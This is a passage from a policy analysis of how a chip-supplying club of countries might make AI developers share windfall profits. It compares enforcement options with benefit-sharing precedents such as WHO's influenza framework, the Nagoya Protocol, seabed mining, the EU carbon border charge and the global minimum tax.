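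In the model, if the leader has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster and values a donated dollar at 60 cents, a pledge of about 29% of the windfall would eliminate the danger. The leader's expected payoff would rise from 80% to 88% of the full prize, even after the donation. Bova and colleagues find that firms are more willing to join when the race is more dangerous.

The paper also concludes that firms usually would not want to leave once they learned who was ahead. The leader might want a weaker Clause, but would still prefer the original to none. The exception is a leader already certain of avoiding disaster, because it gains nothing from the Clause.

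This is a real argument for signing, but it depends heavily on firms responding to weaker competition by being safer. It also no longer applies once the race ends, because the winner has already benefited from a safer race and gains nothing more by paying. The model covers firms leaving during the race but assumes that the winner pays.

### Why a signature may not be enough

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty has to get countries to join, comply and do something substantial, all at the same time. Canada joined the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and promised to cut emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. In 2005 its emissions were about 30% above the target, and its government had given up on meeting it. Canada did this without having become any more powerful, and a developer that had just won a $10 trillion windfall would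 be in a much stronger position to break its promise.

A club could write the duty into a contract and sue, but contract law is better suited to smaller and more predictable debts. In England, for example, courts compensate a party for losses that both sides could have foreseen as not unlikely when they made the contract, and they ignore chances that are merely speculative. If a developer broke the agreement early by transferring an unfinished system to a company that owes nothing, the club would have to persuade a judge that the system had a serious chance of earning more than 1% of world output, which may seem implausible before it happens.

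The court could instead order the developer to do what it promised. But judges have discretion and usually refuse such orders when damages would be adequate. They also will not force a firm to break a contract with a buyer that acted in good faith, so a quick sale of the technology to such a buyer could prevent the order.

An access condition has one legal advantage over a voluntary pledge. English courts will not order a party to keep a promise for which it received nothing in return. An outsider that accepted the duty in exchange for chips would have received something very valuable.

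Once the profits arrive, the amount owed is easier to calculate, but the firm may still do better by refusing to pay. Suppose it owes D, expects to be forced to pay with probability q, and would then face an additional cost F. It pays voluntarily only if D is no more than q · (D + F). In the Windfall Clause example, D is $258 billion a year. Even with an 80% chance of being forced to pay, the firm would refuse unless the additional cost was at least $64.5 billion. Legal fees would be far lower. The club could write a penalty into the contract, but English courts won't enforce penalties that are out of all proportion to the club's legitimate interest.

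### Four ways to collect

A deferred pledge, where the developer pays only if it wins, is the easiest duty to accept because a losing firm owes nothing and a young company can keep its cash for research. It is also the hardest to enforce, because courts or governments must be able to make the winner pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

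A club could avoid this by charging the developer as it uses compute. The club would collect the money before anyone won, and could stop the service if a bill went unpaid. But the developer would pay even if it lost, and the charge wouldn't depend on the size of the windfall. In the 12.5% case, access is worth $250 billion to the developer in advance, about what Nvidia currently earns in a year. Few developers could pay that much. A 10% surcharge on a compute bill of $50 billion a year would be more bearable, but it would raise $5 billion a year and take 50 years to collect $250 billion.

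Equity would tie the payment more closely to the windfall. The developer could give a fund 12.5% of its shares when the developer first received access. This would cost it little cash, and the shares would become very valuable if it won. The fund would already own them, so the winner could not refuse to hand them over. If the developer had only promised the shares, an English court would be more likely to order it to deliver than if it had promised money, because some shares have no substitute on the market.

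Owning shares would still not guarantee the fund any money, because the company could pay no dividends, issue new shares to others, or move its best technology into a separate firm. The agreement would need rules against all of these, and the fund would need a court able to enforce them. Incorporating the parent company in a member state would help. A developer's own government could also seize the shares. Other securities, such as bonds held by a bank in a member state, would be safer from interference, but the developer would have to deposit as much as it might later owe to remove the temptation to default.

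The remaining approach is to keep the winner dependent on the club. If it still needs new chips, spare parts or rented compute, members can demand payment every few months and stop supplying it when a payment is late. Frequent payments help because the winner never owes a very large sum at once. In the $258 billion example, the firm would pay if it expected a cut-off to cost more than about 10% of its profits.

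A World Trade Organization dispute shows that this kind of pressure can work on a powerful state. Barrett recounts that the United States imposed tariffs on steel in 2002 and kept them after losing the case. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including Florida citrus fruit, to start less than a year before a presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due. Both sides expected to keep trading, and the European Union could carry out its threat without much harm to itself.

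A winner in AI might not stay dependent on the members for long. Its systems could help it design chips or find other suppliers, and it could stockpile hardware while it was still paying. Members would also come to depend on the winner. If their hospitals and banks ran on its models, the winner could respond to a cut in chip supplies by switching those models off.

Of these approaches, shares delivered in advance and held in a member state seem the most promising. Continuing supply would be a second source of pressure. A club would have to insist on the shares before sending the first large shipment of chips, when the developer needed access most and its shares were still cheap.

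## Has sharing been the price of access before?

Governments have made access depend on sharing in influenza research, pandemic planning, the use of genetic resources and deep-sea mining. The influenza scheme has the clearest record of collecting money from private firms. The other schemes have mostly struggled because users could get what they needed elsewhere, or because a powerful state did not join.

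### Viruses in exchange for vaccines

A manufacturer needs a new flu virus, or material derived from it, to develop a vaccine against it. Public laboratories in many countries collect samples and share them through a network that the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates. In 2011, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which requires manufacturers to give something in return for samples of the viruses most likely to cause a pandemic.

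According to WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*, any company, university or other body outside the network that receives such a virus must sign a contract with WHO. A public database records each shipment, and a notice in the package tells the recipient that it has to sign. The recipient then chooses its commitments from a list. A vaccine maker might promise WHO part of its output in the next pandemic or a licence to its technology, while a university does not have to promise anything. Under the model contract in WHO's *SMTA 2*, WHO sets the timetable after consulting an advisory group and the recipient.

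WHO lists 15 agreements with makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs, including five multinationals and the largest manufacturer in the developing world. Two large diagnostics makers have also signed, as have 76 universities and research institutions. Without being required to, 29 of those 76 offered to contribute something, mostly training.

Manufacturers that use the network also owe an annual cash contribution, according to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* progress report for 2024. The framework set the total at half the network's running costs, so the contribution is closer to a user fee than a share of profits. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that firms have paid $350 million and that the scheme has supported 86 countries. The payments average about $23 million a year from the whole industry, while the single firm in the Windfall Clause example would owe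 about 11,000 times as much.

Firms have not yet had to keep their larger promises. WHO has contracts for about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antiviral drugs and 250,000 diagnostic kits. If manufacturers made 4 billion doses in the next flu pandemic, WHO could claim about 440 million of them. But the last flu pandemic began in 2009, before the framework existed, so nobody knows whether firms would deliver. A contract between WHO and a manufacturer also does not bind the country where the factory stands, and that country's government might block exports. In 2021, India held back most exports of Covid-19 vaccines during a surge of infections at home.

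Still, the manufacturers did sign and have kept paying, likely in part because they need the network repeatedly. According to WHO's *Influenza*, the network also develops candidate vaccine viruses, which give manufacturers a starting point for production. Flu strains change constantly, so a firm that took one sample and refused to pay would risk its supply for the next vaccine. A club would want AI developers to depend on it in the same continuing way.

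The scheme also let a laboratory receive a virus through the network and pass information about it to a company that had not signed an agreement. Health Policy Watch's *WHA Strengthens Benefit Sharing System For Pandemic Flu Vaccine Development* reports that WHO's members closed this loophole in 2019, eight years after they adopted the framework.

### The Pandemic Agreement

The influenza framework didn't cover Covid-19. Countries in the Global South quickly shared samples of the new virus but were then last in line for vaccines and treatments (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, would extend the exchange to other pathogens with pandemic potential.

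Under Article 12 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement (WHO, 2025), manufacturers would provide more than the influenza contracts have secured. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, treatments and diagnostics as it produced them. Manufacturers would donate at least 10% of their production, and WHO could buy the rest of its share at affordable prices. If they produced 4 billion vaccine doses, WHO would get about 800 million, at least half of them free. WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need.

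None of this is in force. The agreement opens for signature only after members adopt an annex on how the exchange will work, and it then needs 60 ratifications, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. Members have accepted the percentages but disagree about what a manufacturer must sign and when.

In December 2025, more than 80 developing countries submitted draft standard contracts that pharmaceutical manufacturers would have to sign before receiving any samples or data. The contracts would require manufacturers to pay a subscription and share technology and licences. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports that Guyana, speaking for several Caribbean states, argued against leaving the terms to improvised negotiations during a pandemic. An AI club has the same reason to settle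 its terms before anyone wins the AI race.

The European Union's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has criticised this as a "transactional approach". But the EU's own model includes binding contracts, as does the African one, according to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026). The EU and other industrialised countries object to contracts that would apply in full from the earliest stage of research, whatever the user's purpose. They say these would slow research, burden small companies and encourage users to bypass the system.

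The negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline and now have until May 2027. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that after two weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes described considerable progress on both access and sharing. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) keeps the May 2027 target. Even a finished annex may not cover some of the biggest vaccine makers, because the United States left WHO in January 2026. American firms would probably take part only if they chose to or if other governments made them.

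James Love, of the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026) that withholding samples gives the negotiators little reliable power, because laboratories share pathogens widely and manufacturers can find other sources. Proving which sample or sequence a manufacturer used may also be impractical. Love would instead impose the duty when a government authorises a product or allows its sale. The influenza record suggests that he is too pessimistic about inputs in general, since manufacturers did pay for access to a network they needed regularly. But he seems to be right about new pathogens whose sequences are already online.

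### The Nagoya Protocol

Alternative sources are a bigger problem for the Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 addition to the Convention on Biological Diversity. Under it, a company that wants to study a plant, animal or microbe from another country must usually get that country's consent and negotiate how to share any benefits. The Protocol sets no rate, so each user and provider must agree on a price before they know whether the research will produce anything valuable.

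No reliable total exists for the benefits these deals have provided. Users and providers negotiate them separately and keep many confidential, and some of the benefits are training or joint research rather than money.

Companies can often avoid negotiating because scientists publish genetic sequences in free public databases. A company can download a sequence and have a laboratory synthesise the gene without asking the country of origin for a sample. The Protocol covers genetic resources, but its parties have long disagreed about whether that includes information about them, such as sequences.

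If a company is as likely to succeed with the free sequence as with the sample, then p_out equals p_in, and the largest share an outsider would accept falls to M/(p_in · V). This is the ordinary trading profit the sample brings, as a fraction of the expected prize. A company that needs only the sequence gains no trading profit from the sample, so its limit is zero.

In 2024, the parties to the Convention agreed on a partial remedy. Large companies in industries that rely on sequence data, such as drugs and cosmetics, should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue into a shared pool called the Cali Fund. The amount depends on a company's size and industry, so nobody has to trace which sequences it used. An AI club could similarly charge every large developer without having to prove whose chips trained which model. But payments to the fund, like the AI companies' own pledges, are voluntary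 unless a government makes them mandatory.

### Mining the deep seabed

The seabed beyond national waters belongs to no state. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea declared its minerals the common heritage of mankind and created the International Seabed Authority to decide who may mine them.

The original terms were demanding. Under the simplest payment option, a mining company owed 5% of the market value of its metals for the first ten years of production and 12% after that. The company also had to propose two sites of equal estimated value, so that the Authority could reserve one for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. If the Enterprise could not buy equivalent technology on the open market, the company had to transfer its technology to it on fair commercial terms.

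The United States and several other industrial countries, the ones with the technology to mine, objected. A 1994 agreement therefore dropped the compulsory technology transfer and the fixed rates. Payments now only have to fall within the range for similar mining on land, and the Authority was to set them later. Most industrial states then joined the Convention. The United States signed the 1994 agreement but never ratified it or joined the Convention.

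The duty to share is 44 years old, but the Authority has yet to collect a royalty from mining. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that in July the Authority's council again failed to finish the rules for commercial mining. No commercial-scale seabed mining has started anywhere, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026).

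Companies now have another way to get permission to mine the deep seabed. The United States can license its firms under its own 1980 law, and in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to develop the industry. Mongabay's *US deep-sea mining claims in Pacific's high seas now rival the area* (2026) reports that in the main region of interest, between Mexico and Hawaii, companies have applied for or received American rights to an area about half the size of the one the Authority has designated for mining. Some of these claims overlap with sites that the Authority holds in reserve for developing countries.

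The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that applied through an American subsidiary, is the furthest along. It expects a decision on its exploration licence and commercial mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Conservation groups have already sued over the earlier certification of the exploration application. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), officials certified it without letting the public review the relevant documents.

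### How the Convention's members have responded

The Convention already gives its members a reason to refuse minerals mined this way. Article 137 bars them from recognising rights to seabed minerals acquired outside the Convention's rules. According to Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, scholars writing about American licensing have mostly asked whether a non-party can nevertheless gain good title. A member that thought the answer was no could ban imports of the minerals, much as members of the Montreal Protocol banned imports of CFCs from countries outside that treaty.

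No member appears to have done this, though there are no commercial shipments to turn away yet. An import ban announced now would still affect whether investors pay for the ships and processing plants, and the trade will be harder to stop after they have spent the money.

Members have mostly objected. In July they reaffirmed that only the Authority may regulate mining in the area, and discussed asking an international tribunal for advisory opinions on activity outside the Convention, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Greenpeace International (2026), which campaigns against the industry, counts 46 countries in favour of a moratorium. The Authority is also investigating two subsidiaries of The Metals Company over the attempt to mine under American law, according to JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026*.

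Members had a chance to do more in July, when the exploration contract between the Authority and one of those subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources, came up for renewal. The contract let The Metals Company keep its rights under the Convention while it sought permission to mine outside it. The council extended the contract for five years because the subsidiary, which is sponsored by the Pacific island state of Nauru, had met all the criteria. Governments stressed that this was "not a sign of approval", according to Oceanographic's *Deep sea mining*. A tribunal had just rejected a contractor's attempt to block the investigation, which continues.

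Nauru's position is awkward too. Greenpeace International says the subsidiary will pay Nauru if the American one starts mining without the Authority. A country of about 12,000 people could easily get more from a private payment than from its share of a worldwide royalty. A firm may therefore be able to avoid a duty to everyone by paying only the one government that could obstruct it.

Mathlouthi argues that the United States still has duties here to prevent pollution and assess environmental damage, because these duties are customary law, which applies to states whether or not they join a treaty. Mathlouthi treats them as separable from the Convention's bargain over who gets the minerals. If this is right, an outsider can escape a duty to share more easily than a duty not to cause harm, which is discouraging for a club that wants to raise money.

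### What carries over to chips

The four schemes differ most in how easily users could do without the club.

| Scheme | Who held the input | Could users get it elsewhere? | Was the duty fixed in advance? | Did payment follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza framework | Laboratories in WHO's network | Not easily, as they need new strains regularly | Yes, by contract before a pandemic | $350 million in cash, but vaccines are not yet due |
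| Pandemic Agreement | Countries that find a pathogen, and their laboratories | Often, from other laboratories or published sequences | The percentages are, but the contracts are not | No, it is not in force |
| Nagoya Protocol | The country of origin | Often, from public databases | No, each user negotiates | Some, with no reliable total |
| Deep-sea mining | All states, through the Seabed Authority | Possibly, under an American permit | Yes in 1982, but the rates were dropped in 1994 | No royalties, as nobody is mining commercially |

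Chips look easier to withhold than any of these inputs. A laboratory can grow more of a virus from one sample, and a company can copy a sequence for free, but nobody can copy a chip in these ways. The Seabed Authority has even less control than a laboratory, since it can withhold legal permission but cannot physically keep a ship away from the minerals.

The advantage does not extend to model weights and training methods, which can spread much as sequences do.

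Chips also resemble flu samples in that users keep needing newer ones. This makes a regular charge on chips or computing more plausible than the seabed record alone would suggest. But the flu payments are tiny, perhaps too small for firms to bother avoiding, so they are weak evidence that a developer would pay hundreds of billions of dollars for the same kind of access.

Chip suppliers have less reason to insist on sharing terms than countries that supply viruses and genetic resources, many of which expect to receive the resulting vaccines or money themselves. Developing countries have spent years pushing for stronger contracts in the pandemic talks. The Netherlands seems unlikely to put the same effort into a scheme that would mostly benefit other countries.

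A club can still learn from the contracts. Every agreement to supply chips should let the supplier stop supplying them if any company in the buyer's corporate group tries to avoid the duty to share. Otherwise a developer could sign through one subsidiary and build its best models in another. The club might then find, as the Authority's council did, that the subsidiary that signed had met all the criteria.

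The club should also be careful about easing its terms to attract a holdout. The concessions in the 1994 agreement brought in most industrial countries, but members gave up the fixed rates and the technology transfer for everyone, and the United States still stayed out. An AI club could offer a lower rate that takes effect only when a named country ratifies, so that the original terms remain if that country walks away.

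Love's proposal to collect when a product goes on sale would help when control of the input fails. A vaccine maker that used a free sequence still needs a government to approve its vaccine, and a seabed miner still needs someone to buy its metal. An AI developer with chips from outside the club may likewise want customers inside it.

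## How would conditions on sales into members' markets work?

The European Union already charges for imported goods whose makers never accepted its climate rules. Under its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), importers pay for the greenhouse gases that foreign factories released in making certain goods, at roughly the price EU producers pay for their own emissions. A club could similarly charge outsiders for AI sales in its members' markets, and give them credit for anything they already share.

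### How the carbon charge works

A steelmaker in the EU needs a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. It gets some permits free and buys the rest, which can make its steel more expensive than steel from a country with no carbon price. Production and its emissions may then move abroad. The border charge, which is meant to prevent this, covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

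Under the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2023/956* (2023), an importer goes through five steps:

1. It registers as an authorised importer, unless it brings in only small amounts (generally up to 50 tonnes a year).
2. It works out the goods' embedded emissions, meaning the gases released in making them and, for some goods, in generating the electricity used. It can use the factory's actual emissions, if an accredited verifier has checked them, or an official default value.
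3. It subtracts an amount for the free permits that EU producers still receive.
4. It subtracts any carbon price that the producer has already paid abroad, net of rebates.
5. It buys a certificate for each remaining tonne and surrenders the certificates by 30 September of the following year.

The certificate price follows prices in the EU's own permit auctions. The European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates* lists it as €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026. An importer that surrenders too few certificates faces a penalty of €100 a tonne, according to Mondaq's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism CBAM First Release of CBAM Certificate Price*.

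Suppose a firm imported 1,000 tonnes of Indian hot-rolled steel in that quarter. The middle column below uses the default values in GreenSutra's *CBAM Free Allocation Adjustment in 2026*. The right-hand column shows the result if the mill instead proved actual emissions of 2 tonnes per tonne of steel and had paid a carbon tax of €10 a tonne in India.

| | Default values | Verified emissions and a home carbon tax |
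|---|---|---|
| Embedded emissions | 4,708 tonnes | 2,000 tonnes |
| Adjustment for free EU permits | −1,336 tonnes | −1,336 tonnes |
| Emissions to cover | 3,372 tonnes | 664 tonnes |
| Cost at €75.36 a tonne | €254,000 | €50,000 |
| Carbon tax already paid | €0 | −€20,000 |
| **Charge** | **€254,000** | **€30,000** |

The middle column comes to €254.13 per tonne of steel, the same figure Smith (2026) reports for these imports in *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component*. Proving its emissions saves this importer ten times as much as the tax credit does. The default values include a 10% mark-up, which gives foreign mills another reason to disclose their emissions. A club could use a similar default by assuming a large windfall for any developer that won't disclose its accounts.

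The EU also collects the money from the importer, so it never has to bill a steel mill in India. Either the importer or its customs representative has an address in the EU.

### Has it moved other countries to price carbon?

The charge has applied to imports since January 2026, but nobody has paid it because certificates don't go on sale until 1 February 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). Any effect so far must come from countries and firms preparing for the charge.

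The EU is already widening the scheme, because a charge on steel but not on steel goods gives manufacturers a reason to make those goods abroad and import them. On 1 December, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 products that contain a lot of steel or aluminium, starting in 2028. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) reports that this would raise the annual value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion. Both sides still have to adopt the deal formally.

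The deal also allows temporary exemptions for goods in "serious and unforeseen circumstances" that would harm the EU's internal market, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). Argus Media's *CBAM certificate price at €75.28/t CO2e in 2Q26* (2026) reports that the member states' June version would have allowed an exemption if a price stayed more than 50% above its ten-year average for at least six months. An AI club would probably face demands for a similar clause as soon as its members' businesses complained about the cost of AI.

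The charge gives foreign governments a reason to price carbon themselves, because they then keep money that would otherwise go to the EU. In the example, India would collect €20,000 and the importer would pay the EU €20,000 less. But Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, reports that a foreign carbon price earns this credit only if it also applies to goods sold at home, so a government cannot just tax shipments bound for Europe.

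This makes a carbon price a bad deal for many countries. Vietnam sends about 20% of its steel exports to the EU, and its flat-rolled steel faces a charge equivalent to a 12–22% tariff when default emissions values are used, according to IISD's *Navigating EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2026). To collect that money itself, Vietnam would also have to put a carbon price on the other 80% of its steel exports and on the steel it uses at home.

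Turkey probably did respond to the EU's border charge. It sells a lot of steel to the EU, and in July 2025 it passed a law to create an emissions trading system, which the Commission now recognises for credit. The Commission also recognises systems in China, India, South Korea and Britain, but South Korea's dates from 2015 and China's national market opened in 2021, so the EU's 2023 law cannot have caused either. Britain is copying the border charge from 2027, though according to *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027* (Silva, 2026), its version would cost importers much less than the EU's.

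In a December 2025 review, the European Commission counted around 80 carbon-pricing schemes in 95 jurisdictions, covering about 28% of the world's emissions. That total is weak evidence of the effect of the EU's border charge, because many of the schemes are older than the charge. The charge seems to have led a few close trading partners to adopt carbon pricing sooner, but others have resisted it, and Russia has challenged it at the World Trade Organization.

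### A border charge on AI sales

An AI model running in a foreign data centre never passes through customs, but tax offices already collect tax on digital services sold from abroad. Foreign firms that sell digital services to consumers in the EU have to register for value-added tax, and business customers account for the tax themselves. A club could use these tax records to find out how much a developer sells in its members' markets.

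The charge itself could be

m · (D − C)

where D is what the developer would owe worldwide if it had accepted the sharing duty, C is what it already shares, and m is the fraction of its sales that go to members. Multiplying by m keeps each member to its own part of the windfall, so that two clubs could each charge the same developer without collecting twice.

The developer in the Windfall Clause example has profits of $2.47 trillion and a duty of $258 billion, or 10.4% of profits. Suppose its worldwide revenue is $5 trillion, of which $1 trillion comes from members. The table shows the charge in three cases. In the third case, the developer's government makes it pay $100 billion into a global fund, then quietly gives back $60 billion through cheap electricity and tax breaks.

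| | Shares nothing | Shares $100 billion | Shares $100 billion, gets $60 billion back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide duty (D) | $258 billion | $258 billion | $258 billion |
| Credit (C) | $0 | $100 billion | $40 billion |
| Shortfall | $258 billion | $158 billion | $218 billion |
| **Charge, at m = 20%** | **$52 billion** | **$32 billion** | **$44 billion** |
| Charge as a share of sales to members | 5.2% | 3.2% | 4.4% |

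If the developer's profits were split between markets in the same proportions as its sales, it would earn about $494 billion from members, so a $52 billion charge would not make it leave their markets. It might try to pass the charge on to customers, but it would have little reason to if the charge varied with profits, because the most profitable price would be the same with or without the charge. A flat 5.2% levy on revenue would be simpler to collect but would raise prices somewhat, because a sale that only just covered the cost of computing would now lose money.

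The credit would probably do less here than it does for carbon. It prevents double payment, but gives neither governments nor developers much reason to start paying. India can keep the proceeds of a carbon tax, whereas a government that made its AI developer share would have to send the money to other people to earn the credit, so its treasury gains nothing by acting first. The developer loses money by sharing voluntarily, because sharing $100 billion reduces its charge by only $20 billion.

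A club could improve on this by letting the home government keep some of the credited money for its own citizens or direct some to countries it wants to help. Either change would give that government more reason to cooperate, but would leave less money for the people the duty is supposed to benefit.

### Steel is easier to charge than a windfall

A windfall can only be measured from a whole company's accounts, so the club needs reliable figures for the company's profits in every country, including countries that owe the club no cooperation. By contrast, a verifier can work out a steel mill's emissions per tonne by visiting that mill, whatever other plants its owner runs. Large multinationals already report their revenue and profits country by country to tax authorities, which is a start. The Windfall Clause also counts all of a firm's profits, so nobody would have to decide which of them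 came from AI.

Companies can rearrange profits more easily than emissions. Apportioning profits by sales keeps a developer from avoiding payment by booking them in a tax haven, because few of its customers are there, but it does not stop the developer from splitting in two. Under the Windfall Clause schedule, two companies that each earned 1% of world output would owe about $11 billion apiece, or $22 billion together, while a single company with the same total profits would owe $258 billion. A developer would surely consider splitting to save $236 billion a year. To prevent this, the club would have to treat companies with largely the same owners as one and keep track of who owns them.

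Timing is also harder. Steel's emissions have already occurred by the time it reaches a port, so the importer can add them up. An AI developer may lose money for years before its windfall arrives, and a charge on profits would collect nothing until then. By that time, members might already depend on the developer's systems.

The developer might also keep its best AI to itself, use it to design drugs or run factories, and sell members the results. The carbon scheme has the same problem with steel products, but the EU's solution would not work for AI. The EU adds a product to its list only if carbon costs make up at least 5% of the product's total cost, among other tests. If the charge on AI were 5.2%, AI would have to account for about 97% of a product's cost to reach that threshold.

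AI may end up resembling electricity more than steel. The Commission did not consider charging goods made with foreign electricity, on the grounds that virtually all goods use it and nobody could feasibly measure how much each one took to make. A club would have the same difficulty with a car designed with a foreign AI model. It could charge a drug company that the developer plainly owns, but most goods made with an outsider's AI would have to enter without a charge.

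### A ban, and the EU's AI Act

A club that threatened to ban a developer's sales could demand more than a club that only imposed a charge on them. In the example, the charge recovers a fifth of the worldwide duty. A developer that would lose $494 billion a year by leaving should prefer to pay the full duty of $258 billion, if it believes the threat. By the same reasoning, any club whose markets supplied more than about 10.4% of the developer's profits could demand the whole duty.

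That figure is probably too optimistic. If computing power is scarce, a developer that loses its customers in member states can sell the capacity to someone else. If it recovered 60% of the lost profit that way, it would leave, because leaving would cost it only $198 billion.

The few bans so far have involved much smaller demands. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data, and an age check, none of which cost much. In 2024 Meta, by contrast, withheld its new multimodal models from the EU, complaining that the rules were unpredictable.

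The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already makes market access conditional. It applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For the most capable models, they must also assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. Before placing a general-purpose model on the market, a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. This gives the authorities someone to deal with, much as importers do under CBAM.

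None of these duties concerns profits, so sharing would need a new law. The AI Act's penalties would also be too small to enforce it. The Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for the developer in the example is $150 billion, and it would save more than $100 billion by paying the fine instead of sharing its profits, unless the Commission also had the model taken off the market.

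Passing such a law would be difficult. The EU adopted CBAM as an environmental measure, and such measures generally need only a large majority of member states. A charge on profits would look much more like a tax, and EU tax laws need every government to agree. In 2019 a proposed EU-wide tax on digital firms' revenue failed because a few states opposed it, including Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters. Individual countries could act alone, as France did with a digital tax that year, but a developer could leave one country more easily than the whole EU.

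### The global minimum tax

The global minimum tax comes closer to what a sharing club would need, because it lets countries tax profits that a company earned elsewhere. More than 130 countries agreed on its outline in 2021. It applies to multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million and aims for a tax rate of at least 15% in every country where they operate.

Suppose a group earns €10 billion in a country that taxes it at 5%. Ignoring a deduction for local staff and equipment, the shortfall is 10% of the profit, or €1 billion. Three sets of governments can collect it, in this order:

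1. The low-tax country itself can charge a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it doesn't, the country of the group's parent company can collect the money from the parent.
3. If that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can collect it from the local subsidiaries. They divide it according to how many of the group's employees and how much of its physical property each of them hosts.

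The last step is the undertaxed profits rule. Under it, a country cannot protect its companies by staying out, because they still pay the tax, but to foreign governments. Several low-tax countries responded by introducing domestic top-up taxes, including Ireland and Switzerland in 2024 and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates in 2025. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, adopted one at 15%. These responses are better evidence than anything from CBAM that crediting can change what outsiders do, though all of these governments kept the revenue from their new taxes.

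A sharing club could adopt a similar backstop. If neither the developer nor its government paid the $258 billion, members could collect all of it from the developer's local subsidiaries, whereas a border charge would raise $52 billion. Members would probably have to divide the claim among themselves according to the developer's sales in each country, because a developer can serve millions of people in a country where it employs nobody. The developer might also have no subsidiary in such a country, in which case the club would have to collect the money from customers' payments.

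### How the United States got out

The United States never adopted the minimum tax rules, although its negotiators had supported the 2021 agreement. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States and asked for options to retaliate against countries that taxed American companies under it. In May the House of Representatives passed a bill with a provision, known as section 899, that would have raised US taxes on investors and companies from countries with an undertaxed profits rule or a digital services tax. The taxes would have risen by five percentage points a year, up to a total of 20.

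The other G7 governments gave way within weeks, agreeing in June to exempt groups with American parents from both the parent-company rule and the undertaxed profits rule, and Congress dropped section 899. The wider group of countries behind the minimum tax accepted the arrangement in January 2026. Their stated reason was that the United States has its own minimum taxes, though these work differently and can let a company offset low taxes in one country against high taxes in another.

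American groups still owe domestic top-up taxes in the countries where they operate. The United States accepted that a country may tax profits earned on its own territory, but rejected the rules that would have let foreign governments tax an American group's profits elsewhere. This is discouraging for AI because, in the example, a global backstop could reach the whole windfall, while a local charge could reach only a fifth of it.

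American pressure may lead members to drop even local charges. Canada planned a 3% tax on large digital companies' revenue from Canadian users. On 27 June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks because of it, and two days later Canada announced that it would scrap the tax, just before the first payments were due. American companies had expected to owe about $2 billion. The charge in the AI example takes a larger share of sales and about 26 times as much money. American pressure doesn't always succeed, though. Britain kept its 2% digital services tax when it reached a trade deal with the United States in May 2025.

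A sharing club would also struggle to look neutral. Its rules might apply to every developer in the world, but many of the companies it would charge first, including Nvidia, are American. American officials objected to digital taxes for a similar reason, since the revenue thresholds caught mostly American firms.

If the club held together, the most likely outcome would be something like the minimum tax deal, in which members accept an American scheme as equivalent to their own. That could be worthwhile if the American scheme sent money abroad. But the US government might offer something like the Senate bill, which would take half of the AI companies' equity for people in the United States. If members credited that equity in full, C would exceed D, the charge would fall to zero, and nobody outside the United States would receive anything.

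A club's best protection against retaliation is probably its size. The United States could threaten Canada alone over a Canadian tax, but retaliating against the EU, Japan, India and Britain at once would cost American companies and consumers much more. However, the minimum tax also had broad support, and its supporters still preferred granting an exemption to risking a confrontation.

### What American law allows

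The US Supreme Court has made it harder for the president to retaliate with tariffs. In February 2026, it ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise the president to impose them. The president had been using that law to set tariffs at short notice on almost any country.

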